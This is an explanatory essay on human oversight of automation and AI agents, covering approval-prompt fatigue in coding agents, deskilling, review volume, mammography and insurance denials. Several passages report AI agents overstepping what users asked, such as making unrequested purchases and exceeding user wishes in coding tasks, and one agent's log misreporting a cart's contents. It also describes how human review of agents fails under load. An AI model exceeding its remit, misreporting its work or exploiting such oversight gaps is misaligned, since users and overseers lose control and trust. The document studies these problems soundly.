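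In *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed the research and concluded that complacency appears mainly when other tasks compete for attention. Both experts and novices show it, and practice alone does not remove it.

The human-factors researchers Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki raised a good objection to the word "complacency" in 2000. Someone who misses a failure may have been checking as often as they should. Nobody can look at everything, and a sensible person looks less often at whatever seldom goes wrong. Suppose a check takes 30 seconds and catches three errors in four, while an error that gets through takes two hours to repair. Checking every output then saves time only if more than one output in 180 is wrong. A developer who stops checking an agent that fails once in 1,000 outputs is behaving reasonably, as long as two hours of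 repair is the worst that can happen. They are complacent only if a failure could do much more harm than that, or if they have misjudged how often failures occur.

Developers who use coding agents seem to divide their attention in a similar way. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) asked 203 of them how they check the code an agent has written and the commands it asks to run. About half said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code. Of these, 61% also said they often approved at least one type of action without looking closely, compared with 67% of the other developers, a difference that chance could easily explain.

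Developers who knew about the danger did not seem to review agents' actions more closely. Of those who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who had not. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavier users may both hear about more problems and approve more actions. The survey relied on volunteers' accounts of their own habits, though people might be expected, if anything, to overstate how careful they are.

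### One dangerous command among harmless ones

The largest experiment on approval prompts comes from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 7, 2026). The company paid 1,053 professional testers, recruited through a research vendor, to work with its coding agent in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not on what. In each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran, and recorded whether the tester approved it.

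Only 143 testers (13.6%) blocked it. Anthropic also gave the same commands to auto mode, where an automated classifier handles most approvals for the user. The classifier blocked 937 of the commands (89%). The published figures are enough to calculate the overlap between what the testers blocked and what the classifier blocked.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
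| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers did worst where a second check would have been most useful. They blocked 15% of the commands that the classifier also blocked, but only 5% of those it let through. Having a person review the commands the classifier let through would have raised the catch rate from 89.0% to 89.6%. Presumably those commands also looked less alarming to people.

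Anthropic does not report how often the testers refused harmless commands, or how often the classifier would have blocked them. Without these false-alarm rates, nobody can calculate sensitivity for either. A classifier that blocked everything would have had a catch rate of 100%.

Some evidence suggests that the classifier is more selective than that. Anthropic's earlier post *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that it wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 actions from the company's own staff and missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone further than its user wanted. With so few cases, the true miss rate could be from about 9% to 30%. Anthropic has since changed the classifier, partly to catch more attacks, so its current false-alarm rate may be different.

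The nearest substitute for people is everyday use, in which Claude Code's users reject 3% of permission prompts. The testers blocked the dangerous command four or five times as often as users reject an ordinary one. They did notice the danger some of the time, though the two rates come from different groups of people, and users also reject commands that are merely unhelpful.

### Why later testers blocked less

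Testers who met the dangerous prompt early in a session blocked it about 17% of the time, compared with about 5% for those who had already answered 50 or more prompts. Anthropic describes this as people doing worse as sessions got longer.

Each tester saw only one dangerous prompt, however, so the 17% and 5% figures compare different people, those who met the prompt early and those who met it late. Only testers whose sessions produced more than 50 prompts could be in the late group, and they may have been quicker to click from the start or had tasks that needed more commands. The post does not report whether the prompt was placed at random or how many testers were in each group, so the 5% could be based on a handful of people.

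If the decline is real, tiredness could cause it, but so could learning. By the formula for successes and failures, someone with no prior opinion would put the probability that the next prompt is dangerous at 1 in 7 after seeing 5 harmless prompts, and at 1 in 52 after seeing 50. With a sensitivity of 2 and equal costs, the formula for β then gives an ideal catch rate that falls from 54% to 17%. The testers' catch rate fell about as steeply, but from a much lower level. An experimenter could tell the two causes apart by giving some testers a break after the fiftieth prompt, which would relieve tiredness without changing their expectations.

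People block a much larger share of bad actions when bad actions are common. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 34 people from outside the software industry approved or denied each of 18 actions by a simulated assistant. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass. Participants blocked 59.6% of these and allowed 94.1% of the necessary ones, which corresponds to a sensitivity of about 1.8. Suppose people with that sensitivity faced one bad action in 50 instead of seven in 18, and weighed missed bad actions against blocked necessary ones as these participants apparently did. The formula predicts that they would block about 5% of the bad actions.

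That prediction is only a rough guide to Anthropic's result. Yan's actions were mostly mild, and participants may have been happy with some of them. For example, 30 of the 34 approved an unrequested call to the airport to confirm a flight. A clearly dangerous command should be easier to recognise and worth more caution. Still, a rate as low as 13.6% could occur without anyone being exhausted.

Some testers may have read the command without understanding it. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and found 31 in which the approval prompt had told the user too little. For example, a request to run setup.py looks routine, but approving it allows whatever the file contains. Reading the prompt more carefully would not help. Anthropic calls its commands clearly dangerous, but how clear the danger was depends on who read them. Its post refers to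 "professional testers", while an Anthropic chart that the programmer Willison (2026) describes on his blog refers to "paid developers".

The testers may have been more careful than they would be at home because they knew someone was evaluating them. The test environment could also have made them less careful, since they had no code of their own to lose, and approving a destructive command in a throwaway environment is a much smaller mistake than approving it on a company's database.

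Anthropic also had a reason to want this result, since it published the study to justify making auto mode the default for most paying users. The result is still some evidence, because the gap is so large. If developers working on their own projects blocked such commands three times as often as these testers, they would block 41% of them, less than half of the classifier's share. Willison, who has often warned about the security of coding agents, accepts that asking people to click "OK" every few steps doesn't lead to safe behaviour, but he points out that the classifier would have let 11% of the dangerous commands through. Anthropic advises users to keep reviewing high-stakes changes to production infrastructure.

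### Approvals in everyday use

Anthropic takes the 97% approval rate for permission prompts as a sign that many users click without reading, though careful reviewers might approve just as many. The rejection rate for the plans that Claude presents before starting work is more revealing. Users reject 39% of them, so they evidently do read some of what the agent shows them.

Still, the two figures reflect more than attention. A plan is written in ordinary language, and a user can dislike it for many reasons unrelated to safety, so there is more to reject. By the formula for β, people who find something objectionable in four out of ten plans should also be much more willing to object to the next one. The contrast suggests that reviewers do better when they see fewer items, can understand each one, and each has a fair chance of being wrong, but it can't show which of these conditions matters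 most.

The 97% also excludes users who have stopped answering prompts. A quarter of interactive sessions begin in a mode that skips permission checks, and 62% of users have either used that mode or told Claude Code to stop asking about a shell command. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), which draws on interviews with 18 software practitioners and a survey of another 115, warns against treating repeated approvals as a settled preference, because they may come from fatigue. A tool that learns its user's preferences from these approvals could end up automating decisions the user made without paying attention.

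Anthropic also had a model grade the harm in real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not asked for appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. These are shares of flagged sessions, so they don't show how often such harm occurs across all sessions in either mode. Users also chose their own mode, and those who chose manual approval may have been doing riskier work.

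### Losing the skill

A rested reviewer with nothing else to do can still fail through lack of practice. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* argues that people stay competent to oversee a system by doing the work that the system now does. It gives the example of a lawyer who spends two years reviewing AI-drafted contracts and gradually gets worse at noticing what a contract has left out. The article is an opinion piece and includes no measurements of skill loss. Bainbridge made much the same point about plant operators in 1983.

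The best-known measurements come from *Endoscopist Deskilling Risk After Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025). Four Polish centres introduced an AI tool that marks possible polyps on the screen during a colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a camera. From then on, whether the doctor used the tool depended on the date of the examination. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the tool arrived with those done without it in the three months after. The share in which the doctor found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% of 795 examinations to 22.4% of 648.

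A fall of six percentage points is unlikely to be due to chance, since the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1.6 to 10.5 points. The doctors were experienced, and each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. If they did become worse at finding adenomas on their own, it took only three months.

But the study compared two periods, and more than the doctors' skill may have changed between them. The number of colonoscopies, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may have been more hurried or tired. The patients may also have been different. In the later period, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of the examinations in which they used AI, compared with 28.4% of unaided examinations a few months earlier. AI assistance usually raises detection, so this hints that the later patients had fewer adenomas or that working conditions had become worse, but the difference is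 small enough to be chance.

The result also doesn't show whether the doctors lost skill or only changed their habits. A doctor used to seeing marks on the screen may search less actively without them, yet still be able to search as before. A change in habit would be easier to reverse than a loss of skill. To distinguish the two, researchers could test the same doctors on recorded examinations with known adenomas, before the tool arrives and at intervals afterwards, and include a group that never uses it.

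In software, most of the evidence so far is self-reported. One participant in *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), an interview study of how people oversee AI, said that their coding skills were "getting rusty" because they generated everything with AI. Beginners may never acquire the skill at all. Salerno and colleagues cite a study by Balepur and colleagues in which students using coding agents did better on their tasks at first but understood the code less well.

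How much a loss of skill matters for review depends on which skills the reviewer needs. Someone who checks code all day still gets plenty of practice at reading it, and may have little need to write it quickly. Finding what the system has left out is harder, because nothing on the screen points to it. With the AI's prompts on, the breast-screening readers caught far fewer of the cancers it had missed, though their skills were presumably intact. A reviewer who has also lost the habit of searching unaided would probably do even worse, but no study has followed reviewers long enough to measure this.

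## What time pressure and volume do to review

Even a skilled and rested reviewer needs time to judge each item. The reviewer in the earlier example, who checks 400 items a day, has 54 seconds for each one if reviewing fills six hours. If the AI system's output doubles and nobody hires a second reviewer, the time per item falls to 27 seconds.

Reviewers tend to find obvious errors quickly and subtle ones slowly, so the catch rate rises steeply at first and then levels off. A simple curve with this shape is

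catch rate = 0.9 × (1 − e^(−*t*/30)),

where *t* is the time per item in seconds. On this curve the reviewer never catches more than 90% of errors, and catches 75% when there are 54 seconds for each item, as in the earlier example. The numbers are invented, but other curves that level off give a similar pattern. The table assumes that 1% of items are wrong.

| Items a day | Time per item | Catch rate | Errors caught | Errors missed |
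|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 54 seconds | 75% | 3.0 of 4 | 1.0 |
| 800 | 27 seconds | 53% | 4.3 of 8 | 3.7 |
| 1,600 | 13.5 seconds | 33% | 5.2 of 16 | 10.8 |

When the volume doubles, the reviewer misses almost four times as many errors, because there are twice as many to find and less time to find each one. The reviewer also catches more errors, but on this curve the number never exceeds about 6.5 a day, however many items arrive.

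Reading half of the 800 items properly and passing the rest unread would be worse here, since the reviewer would catch only 3 of the 8 errors. But on this curve the catch rate rises from the first second, whereas someone reviewing code first has to work out what the change is for. Suppose this takes 20 seconds per item, and the catch rate then climbs to the same 75% at 54 seconds. At 27 seconds it would be only 28%, so the reviewer would catch 2.2 errors by hurrying through everything and 3 by reading half. Hurrying therefore does less damage when a reviewer can understand an item at a glance than when each item needs background.

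### Queues and many agents

Items also arrive unevenly, so a queue can form even when the reviewer has enough time on average. For a single reviewer, with items arriving at random and review times that vary widely, the standard result is

average wait = average review time × *ρ* / (1 − *ρ*),

where *ρ* is the share of the reviewer's time that the work fills. If a code review takes 30 minutes on average, the waits are as follows.

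| Reviewer's time filled | Average wait before the review starts |
|---|---|
| 50% | 30 minutes |
| 80% | 2 hours |
| 90% | 4.5 hours |
| 95% | 9.5 hours |
| 99% | 49.5 hours |

When reviewers' workload rises from 50% to 95% of their capacity, the work less than doubles, but items wait 19 times as long. At 95%, reviewers have little spare time to clear a sudden batch of items. At 100% and above, the backlog keeps growing until the company adds reviewers, the reviewers spend less time on each item, or some items go through without review.

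Approval prompts work differently because the agent usually stops until it gets an answer. If an agent works for five minutes between prompts and the user needs 30 seconds to answer each one, the user can keep up with at most 11 agents. With 20 agents, each one gets an answer only every ten minutes and is idle for half of that time, so they do only as much work as ten agents that never wait. The user then has a strong reason to answer faster or to let the agents act without asking.

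*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government by Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), lists oversight that "saturates faster than humans can intervene" as one of the dangers of interacting agents. Agents that send work to one another can also produce much activity that never appears in an approval prompt.

Public code repositories offer some evidence of this saturation. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) measured how often someone other than the author formally reviewed changes to the repositories of 224 organisations with AI projects. For "fleet operators", people who run many agents at once, the rate was about 50% in early 2024, before the study could detect any use of AI in the changes. It later fell below 30%. Among repositories that stayed active throughout, it fell only to about 40%, so roughly half of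 the drop seems to come from changes in which repositories the study counted.

### Experiments with a clock

In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2023), participants chose medicines for imaginary aliens by applying a set of rules to their symptoms. The AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, one that worked but was not the best 20% of the time, and a wrong one 20% of the time. In the second of two experiments, 316 people worked for 20 minutes. Half saw no timer. The others saw one clock for the whole session and another that counted down from 60 seconds for each alien, though they could take longer.

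The table compares people with and without a timer. "Bad advice" means a recommendation that was wrong or not the best. In the accuracy score, choosing a medicine that worked but was not the best earns half a point.

| | Followed bad advice | Seconds per alien | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | 86 → 44 | 66% → 51% |
| AI's advice shown first | 41% → 59% | 76 → 41 | 77% → 74% |
| Own answer first, then the AI's advice | 36% → 44% | 79 → 55 | 79% → 76% |

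People who saw the AI's advice first followed bad advice much more often when they had a timer, but their accuracy fell by only three points, compared with 15 for people without AI. The advice therefore prevented most of the loss of accuracy from hurrying, although it was wrong or second-best four times in ten. Half of the bad recommendations were still medicines that worked, and accepting one under a deadline can be sensible.

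People under time pressure also treated more aliens, so the number of bad recommendations they followed rose more steeply than the percentages did. At these speeds, a person treats about 16 aliens in 20 minutes without a timer and 29 with one. The number of bad recommendations they follow rises from between two and three to about seven. Whether the timer does more good than harm depends on how the harm of a bad prescription compares with the benefit of treating 13 more aliens.

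The first experiment, with 159 people, found no significant increase in how often people followed bad advice under time pressure. Each person alternated between five-minute blocks with and without a timer. After working with the timer, people kept up the faster pace without it, which made the two kinds of block harder to compare. If this also happens at work, reviewers could keep rushing after a busy week's backlog has cleared, but nobody in the experiment worked for longer than 20 minutes.

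Some people relied on the AI far more than others. Swaroop and colleagues could use the first half of a session to predict who would often follow bad advice in the second half, but personality questionnaires predicted this only weakly, if at all. The half of people who followed bad advice less did better than both the AI alone and people working without it, while the more reliant half did not consistently beat the AI.

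Time pressure can also make people rely on the AI less. In *How Time Pressure in Different Phases of Decision-Making Influences Human-AI Collaboration*, Cao, Gomez and Huang (2023) had people answer first and then see the AI's suggestion. Giving them less time for the first answer had no consistent effect on reliance, but giving them less time to reconsider usually made them follow the AI less. Plausibly, people in a hurry stay with the answer they already have, which is the AI's if they saw it first and their own if they had already committed to one. The small rise among people who answered first in the alien experiment does not fit this explanation well, but it may be noise.

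The alien experiments tested members of the public on puzzles. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) tested 28 people who work in pathology, most with over 15 years' experience. The participants estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI's estimate. They had a ten-second countdown for half of the images. The AI was real, and it was very accurate on only about half of the images.

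When the experts worked alone, their average error rose from 13.6 to 15.3 percentage points under the countdown. With the AI, it rose only from 11.7 to 12.2, so the AI again offset most of the added error from hurrying. To measure reliance, Rosbach and colleagues calculated how far each expert had moved from their first estimate towards the AI's, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (all the way). The average rose from 0.48 to 0.54 under the countdown. Some of that rise may be noise, because the measure ignores the direction in which people moved. An expert who ignored the AI but gave a different estimate two weeks later would score above 0.

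Experience mattered more than the countdown. Each step up in experience, for example from 5–10 years to 10–15, was associated with a reliance score about 0.06 lower, a difference as large as the countdown's whole effect.

One common genetic test requires a tumour share of at least 25%, so it matters whether an estimate falls above or below that threshold. In 38 of 560 estimates (7%), an expert who had been on the right side of the threshold when working alone moved to the wrong side when the AI was wrong. This happened in 19 of 280 estimates with the countdown and 19 of 280 without it. The average error in these cases was larger with the countdown, at 27.8 points against 19.4, and Rosbach and colleagues conclude that time pressure makes automation bias more severe. But with only 19 cases in each group, the difference is about 1.3 standard errors, so chance could easily explain it. The AI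 also moved experts from the wrong side to the right one in 29 cases.

Participants in both studies had a deadline for each item. Hospitals and software companies more often give reviewers a pile of work and let them decide how long to spend on each item, or whether to look at it at all.

### When skipping a check is reasonable

Reviewers with more work than time have to leave some of it out, and sometimes they should. Let *p* be the base rate of errors, *c* the catch rate, *L* the loss avoided by catching an error and *k* the cost of a check. Skipping the check is reasonable when

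*p* × *c* × *L* < *k*.

This rule gives the earlier threshold of one wrong output in 180 for a developer whose checks take 30 seconds and whose repairs take two hours. The cost *k* should include the time lost to false alarms and, for a reviewer who cannot check everything, the errors that the same time would have caught elsewhere. As volume grows, more items should therefore become safe to skip relative to the alternatives.

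This calculation goes wrong if the developer underestimates the base rate. Suppose that 1% of outputs are wrong and the developer, now in a hurry, catches only half of the errors. A check still takes 30 seconds and saves 0.01 × 0.5 × 7,200 = 36 seconds on average, so it is narrowly worth doing. But the developer has seen errors in only 0.5% of outputs and takes that to be the base rate. They therefore estimate that a check saves only 18 seconds, and they stop checking. After that they find no errors, so their estimate of the base rate falls further.

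Here the mistake wastes only six seconds per output, but it does far more harm when an error can cause serious damage. If an error could destroy 2,000 hours of work, a 30-second check that catches half of such errors is worthwhile even if only one output in 120,000 contains one. Nobody can learn from their own experience whether the true rate is above or below that, because by the rule of three, a reviewer would need to see about 360,000 outputs without such an error to be reasonably sure that it was below. For these errors, people have to set a rule in advance based on how much harm the action could do, and follow it however well the system has performed.

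Reviewers can also overestimate their catch rate. The 1,053 testers who reviewed a coding agent's commands blocked 14% of the dangerous ones. At that rate, if 1% of outputs are wrong, the developer would save about 10 seconds for every 30 seconds spent checking. A company that counts on such a check may leave out a better safeguard.

### A simulated reviewer who tires

The rule treats each check as separate, but one check may leave the reviewer less able to do the next. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated this for an AI agent whose riskier actions go to a human. Each of 125 actions got a risk score, from fixed rules in clear cases and from a language model in the rest, and every action above a chosen score went to a simulated reviewer. The reviewer's reliability after ℓ reviews was

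*r*(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − *C*)).

The reviewer catches every dangerous action for the first *C* reviews. After that, reliability drops by two percentage points with each review, down to a minimum of 20%. With *C* = 25, reliability falls to 50% after 50 reviews and to the minimum after 65. Turan varied the share of actions that went to the reviewer and counted the dangerous ones that got through, either because the reviewer never saw them or was too tired to catch them.

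| Reviews before the reviewer tires (*C*) | Best share to escalate | Dangerous actions let through at that share | Let through when everything is escalated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

In Turan's simulation of a reviewer who tires after 25 items, escalating 64% of the actions lets 42% of the dangerous ones through, while escalating everything lets 57% through. Turan acknowledges that this is a simulation and that the fatigue curve is assumed. No human reviewer took part, so the results are not evidence that people tire this way or that 64% is a good share in practice.

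The percentages also depend on the set of actions, which Turan made deliberately difficult and labelled himself. He classed two thirds of them as needing approval or blocking, a far higher share than in ordinary use. The simulated reviewer starts out perfect, unlike real reviewers, and never takes a break.

The result also depends on the reviewer taking actions in the order they arrive. Escalating more harmless actions does damage because they tire the reviewer before a dangerous one arrives. If the reviewer could take the actions with the highest risk scores first, escalating the rest would do no harm in this model, because they would come last and even a tired reviewer would catch a fifth of the dangerous ones among them. An auditor can sort yesterday's transcripts this way, but someone answering an agent's approval prompts usually can't because the agent is waiting, so the simulation is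 more relevant to approvals.

### A company that doubled its output of code

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a medium-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double the number of pull requests they completed. A pull request is a proposed change to the code, which a colleague usually reviews before it becomes part of the product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed the records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21 to 44 a month. By the end, AI wrote about 90% of them, according to the company's labels.

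The company also had more developers by then, so the number of pull requests was 3.1 times as high as in early 2025, while the number of human reviewers was only 1.5 times as high. The share of pull requests with at least one human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a comment from a human reviewer fell from 39% to 21%. AI review rose from about 19% to 84%.

These shares are easier to interpret as numbers of pull requests. The table starts with 100 before the mandate, which become 310 afterwards.

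| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| A human reviewed and commented | 39 | 65 |
| A human approved without comment | 50 | 146 |
| No human review | 11 | 99 |
| Total | 100 | 310 |

There were now 1.5 times as many reviewers, so the 65 reviews with comments are equivalent to 43 from the original number of reviewers, hardly more than the original 39. He and his colleagues also found in the individual records that the median reviewer still wrote about three commented reviews a month, while their silent approvals roughly doubled. It looks as if people had a fairly fixed amount of careful reviewing to give, and nearly all the extra work was approved quickly or went through without human review. About nine times as many changes now had no human review, and the median change grew from 35 lines to 61.

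Even so, the share of the company's pull requests that reversed an earlier one fell slightly. After an AI-written change, its author was no more likely to follow up with a bug fix than with a new feature.

Much of the lost human review may never have caught anything important, and reviewers may have dropped the checks least worth doing. Or the AI reviewers may have caught what people used to catch. He and colleagues could not separate these explanations, and they warn that counting reversals misses defects, service failures and code that becomes harder to maintain. People also reverse a change only after noticing a fault, and fewer people were now reading the code. So the figures are evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, but they cannot rule out slower damage.

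The company gave its staff unlimited AI tools and had many new repositories, so it may have had an easier time than most. Interviews in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) suggest that other teams also adopt AI reviewers as the number of pull requests grows. Saoud Khalifah, the head of a company that sells AI verification, told IT Brew in *Why developer review requires a hybrid strategy* that a person would need weeks to read what an agent changes, which would cancel the gain in productivity. He has a commercial interest in this claim, but it fits the skipping rule, under which a longer check has to prevent more harm to be worthwhile.

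Human review is even scarcer in open-source projects. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) looked at 33,596 pull requests that agents wrote for popular repositories. It found no recorded review for 61% of them, and most of the rest had reviews only from other agents. People left a recorded review on about 16%. Maintainers can read a change without leaving a comment, so the share that people actually reviewed is higher.

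Reviewers in these projects do not seem to give more attention to the contributors they know least. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that, among accepted changes that people had made with AI, 87% of those from outsiders to that part of the code had no feedback from another person, compared with 61% of those from its main owners. The outsiders may mostly have taken on small, safe tasks, but if they did not, the maintainers were skipping checks that they should keep under the rule.

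### Mammograms read in 16 seconds

Breast screening shows the effects of quick review more clearly, because doctors later find out whether a woman they recalled has cancer. In *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025) followed 461,818 women at 12 German sites. Two radiologists read each woman's scans, and each could choose whether to use viewing software with AI. The software tagged more than half of the examinations as normal. It rated about 1.5% as highly suspicious, and for these it raised an alert only if the radiologist had already judged the examination normal.

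Radiologists using the software spent a median of 16 seconds on examinations tagged as normal, 30 seconds on those without a tag and 99 seconds on those with an alert. The researchers could not measure reading times without the software, so they could not tell how much time it saved. Radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without it, and recalled about the same share of women for further tests in both groups.

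The study did not assign examinations at random. Some radiologists used the AI software to read the examinations tagged as normal and switched to other software for the rest. Eisemann and colleagues corrected for this statistically, and the unadjusted rates are closer together, at 6.4 and 6.0. The authors' affiliations also include Vara, which makes the software.

We can roughly apply the skipping rule to these data. In the AI group, radiologists found only 20 cancers in 154,891 examinations tagged as normal. If both radiologists took the mean time of 39 seconds per examination, they spent about 3,400 hours on them, or 170 hours per cancer. Their readings also led to the recall of 1,885 women who turned out not to have cancer. Eisemann and colleagues calculated that if nobody had read these examinations, detection would have been 16.7% higher than without AI, instead of 17.6%, and recalls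 would have been 15% lower.

So there is a case for leaving the examinations that the software calls normal unread, provided that it stays as accurate as it was. If it got worse and nobody read those examinations, the missed cancers would be found only when women developed symptoms or came to their next screening.

The tag may also have made radiologists less likely to find the few cancers that the AI missed. Among examinations that the AI judged normal, they found 1.3 cancers per 10,000 in the AI group and 2.3 per 10,000 in the group read without the AI software. The gap is about two standard errors, and it may partly reflect which examinations radiologists chose to read with AI. If the tag caused all of it, radiologists in the AI group overlooked about 16 cancers they would otherwise have found. The alerts led them to 204 cancers, although the second radiologist might have caught some anyway.

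MASAI, the Swedish screening trial mentioned earlier, provides stronger evidence because it randomly assigned women to AI or ordinary screening. The AI's risk score determined whether one radiologist or two read each scan, which reduced the number of readings by 44%. Radiologists in the AI group still found more cancers. The follow-up results, published in *The Lancet* in January 2026, cover cancers diagnosed between screening rounds, some of which the radiologists had missed. The rate of cancers diagnosed between rounds was 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the other. The difference could be due to chance, but there was no sign that fewer readings had led to more missed cancers.

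### Claims denied in 1.2 seconds

Doctors at the American health insurer Cigna signed off denials they had barely looked at, according to a 2023 ProPublica investigation. A computer program compared each patient's diagnosis with the tests and treatments the company accepted for it, and picked out the claims that did not match. Doctors could then reject these claims in batches. Over two months in 2022, they denied more than 300,000 claims, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed ProPublica's account of the process.

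At that speed, 300,000 claims take 100 hours of doctors' time. At the 16 seconds that German radiologists spent on a scan tagged as normal, the same claims would have taken over 1,300 hours. The radiologists also opened every scan, while Cigna's doctors could reject a claim without opening the patient's file. The radiologists could overrule the software in either direction. The screening programme recorded how many cancers they found, whereas a wrong denial would usually be discovered only if the patient appealed.

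Patients sued Cigna in California in July 2023. Since 2025, California law has required a doctor or other qualified health professional, not an AI system alone, to decide whether treatment is medically necessary. Such a rule does not by itself prevent the kind of denials ProPublica described, because a doctor signed those too.

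## How traces and explanations shape the reviewer's confidence

Cigna's doctors did not have to open the file, but a reviewer who does can still be misled by it. The record of an AI agent's run is long, but most of it is the agent's own account of its work. Magentic-UI, a Microsoft system whose agent browses the web and runs code, displays a plan, a line of text for each action, summaries of groups of actions, screenshots and a final answer. Coding agents usually add test results.

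Reviewers can mistake an agent's plan, written reports, summary, screenshots or passing tests for proof that its answer is right. A plan records what the agent intended to do, which may differ from what it did. The agent's written reports can be false. A summary can leave out the one small choice that made the answer wrong. A screenshot is better evidence because the agent did not write it, but it shows only the part of the page visible at that moment. Passing tests show only that the code handles the cases tested.

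### Developers' shortcuts

For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers who used coding agents at work at least weekly. The developers rarely watched an agent while it worked, perhaps because they gave it small tasks that it finished quickly. They did most of their checking afterwards and had found ways to shorten it.

Some developers judged the agent's work by its plan. They had often put a lot of effort into drafting it with the agent, and a plan is much quicker to read than code. One developer, who looked at the plan and the result, said, "I don't care what it does in between." Others relied on tests, and one argued that if people could guarantee good tests, nobody would need to look at the code. Many also skimmed, for example by scanning the names of new functions or comparing the agent's stated reasons with its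 changes. That comparison can reveal a change that does not match the reasons, but not a mistake in the reasons themselves.

Developers also tended to trust the agent on subjects they did not know. One had delivered a feature in Go, a programming language they had not known a month earlier. They had reviewed every line and thought the code "looked legit". Another gave the same request to two agents and felt more confident when the answers agreed. Agreement is weaker evidence of correctness when the agents make the same mistakes. Suppose each is wrong 10% of the time. If their errors are independent, at most about one agreed answer in 80 is wrong. If the second agent repeats half of the first one's mistakes, about one agreed answer in 18 is wrong.

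The developers took these shortcuts because code someone else wrote is slow to read, and after each correction they had to reread all of it in case the agent had changed other parts. They also checked more carefully when the stakes were higher. One developer, whose code had to fit into a larger system, read and approved every line, while another let the agent "run wild" on prototypes. Dhanorkar and colleagues regard the shortcuts as necessary adaptations, not laziness. The interviews took place in July and August 2025, and 12 of the 17 developers worked at Microsoft, as the researchers did. Interviews can't measure how often a shortcut lets an error through.

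### Reasonable steps, wrong answer

In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) measured some of these errors in three studies of Magentic-UI. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company. Most of the researchers worked at Microsoft, which developed Magentic-UI.

In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once and could step in whenever they liked. One task was to calculate how much a family of four would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium instead of daily tickets. Ten of the 12 attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six of them, the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it. Three participants noticed the estimate, but none arrived at the right figure. The agent also usually assumed that the family lived outside Washington State, which affected the price, and only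 two participants noticed.

In another task, a participant added garlic puffs and fries to a pizza order. The agent's log listed three items as added to the cart, and the participant believed it, but the cart in the browser held only two.

The researchers had chosen tasks that sometimes caused errors, so these failure rates are a poor guide to everyday use. The comments are more useful. Participants found the trace long and repetitive, and many looked only at the final answer unless something in it seemed odd. An estimated ticket price does not look odd, so these participants could miss it. One participant noticed that the agent was not using the official website but decided to trust it anyway.

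For the second study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues made three shorter displays of finished runs: a flowchart of the agent's steps, a short text with links to screenshots, and a "specification", which was a checklist of what the answer had to satisfy, followed by the assumptions the agent had made. Participants recognised that the agent's answer was wrong or unproven in 9 of 23 cases with the flowchart, 12 of 23 with the text and 15 of 23 with the specification.

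Each display came with different tasks, so the flowchart may have had the harder ones. But participants' explanations also suggest a problem with displaying the process. When they accepted a wrong answer, they often wrote that the agent had gone about the task sensibly. One wrote, "I think I could follow a similar process as it did." An agent that opens the right website but misreads a price produces the same outline as one that reads the price correctly, so a sensible outline is weak evidence that the answer is right. Leaving out the process, as the specification did, also caused problems. Participants went back to the full trace more often, and some could not tell how the pieces fitted together.

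### A better display and misplaced confidence

The third study compared the original display with a new one that combined the full trace with the specification. Clicking a requirement took the reviewer to the relevant text or screenshot. Twelve new participants each judged eight finished answers, four with each display, and half of the answers were wrong. The counts below were calculated from the published percentages and averages.

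| | Original display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers rejected | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Correct answers accepted | 22 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| Average time to reject a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |
| Confidence when accepting a correct answer (1 to 7) | 5.0 | 4.7 |

Participants caught the same number of errors with the new display as with the old one. Overall accuracy rose from 73% to 77%, entirely because they raised two fewer false alarms. With the new display, they rejected wrong answers about 40 seconds sooner but were more confident in the wrong answers they accepted.

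The researchers report these differences as Hedges' *g*, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, with a correction for small samples. A value of 0.2 counts as small and 0.8 as large.
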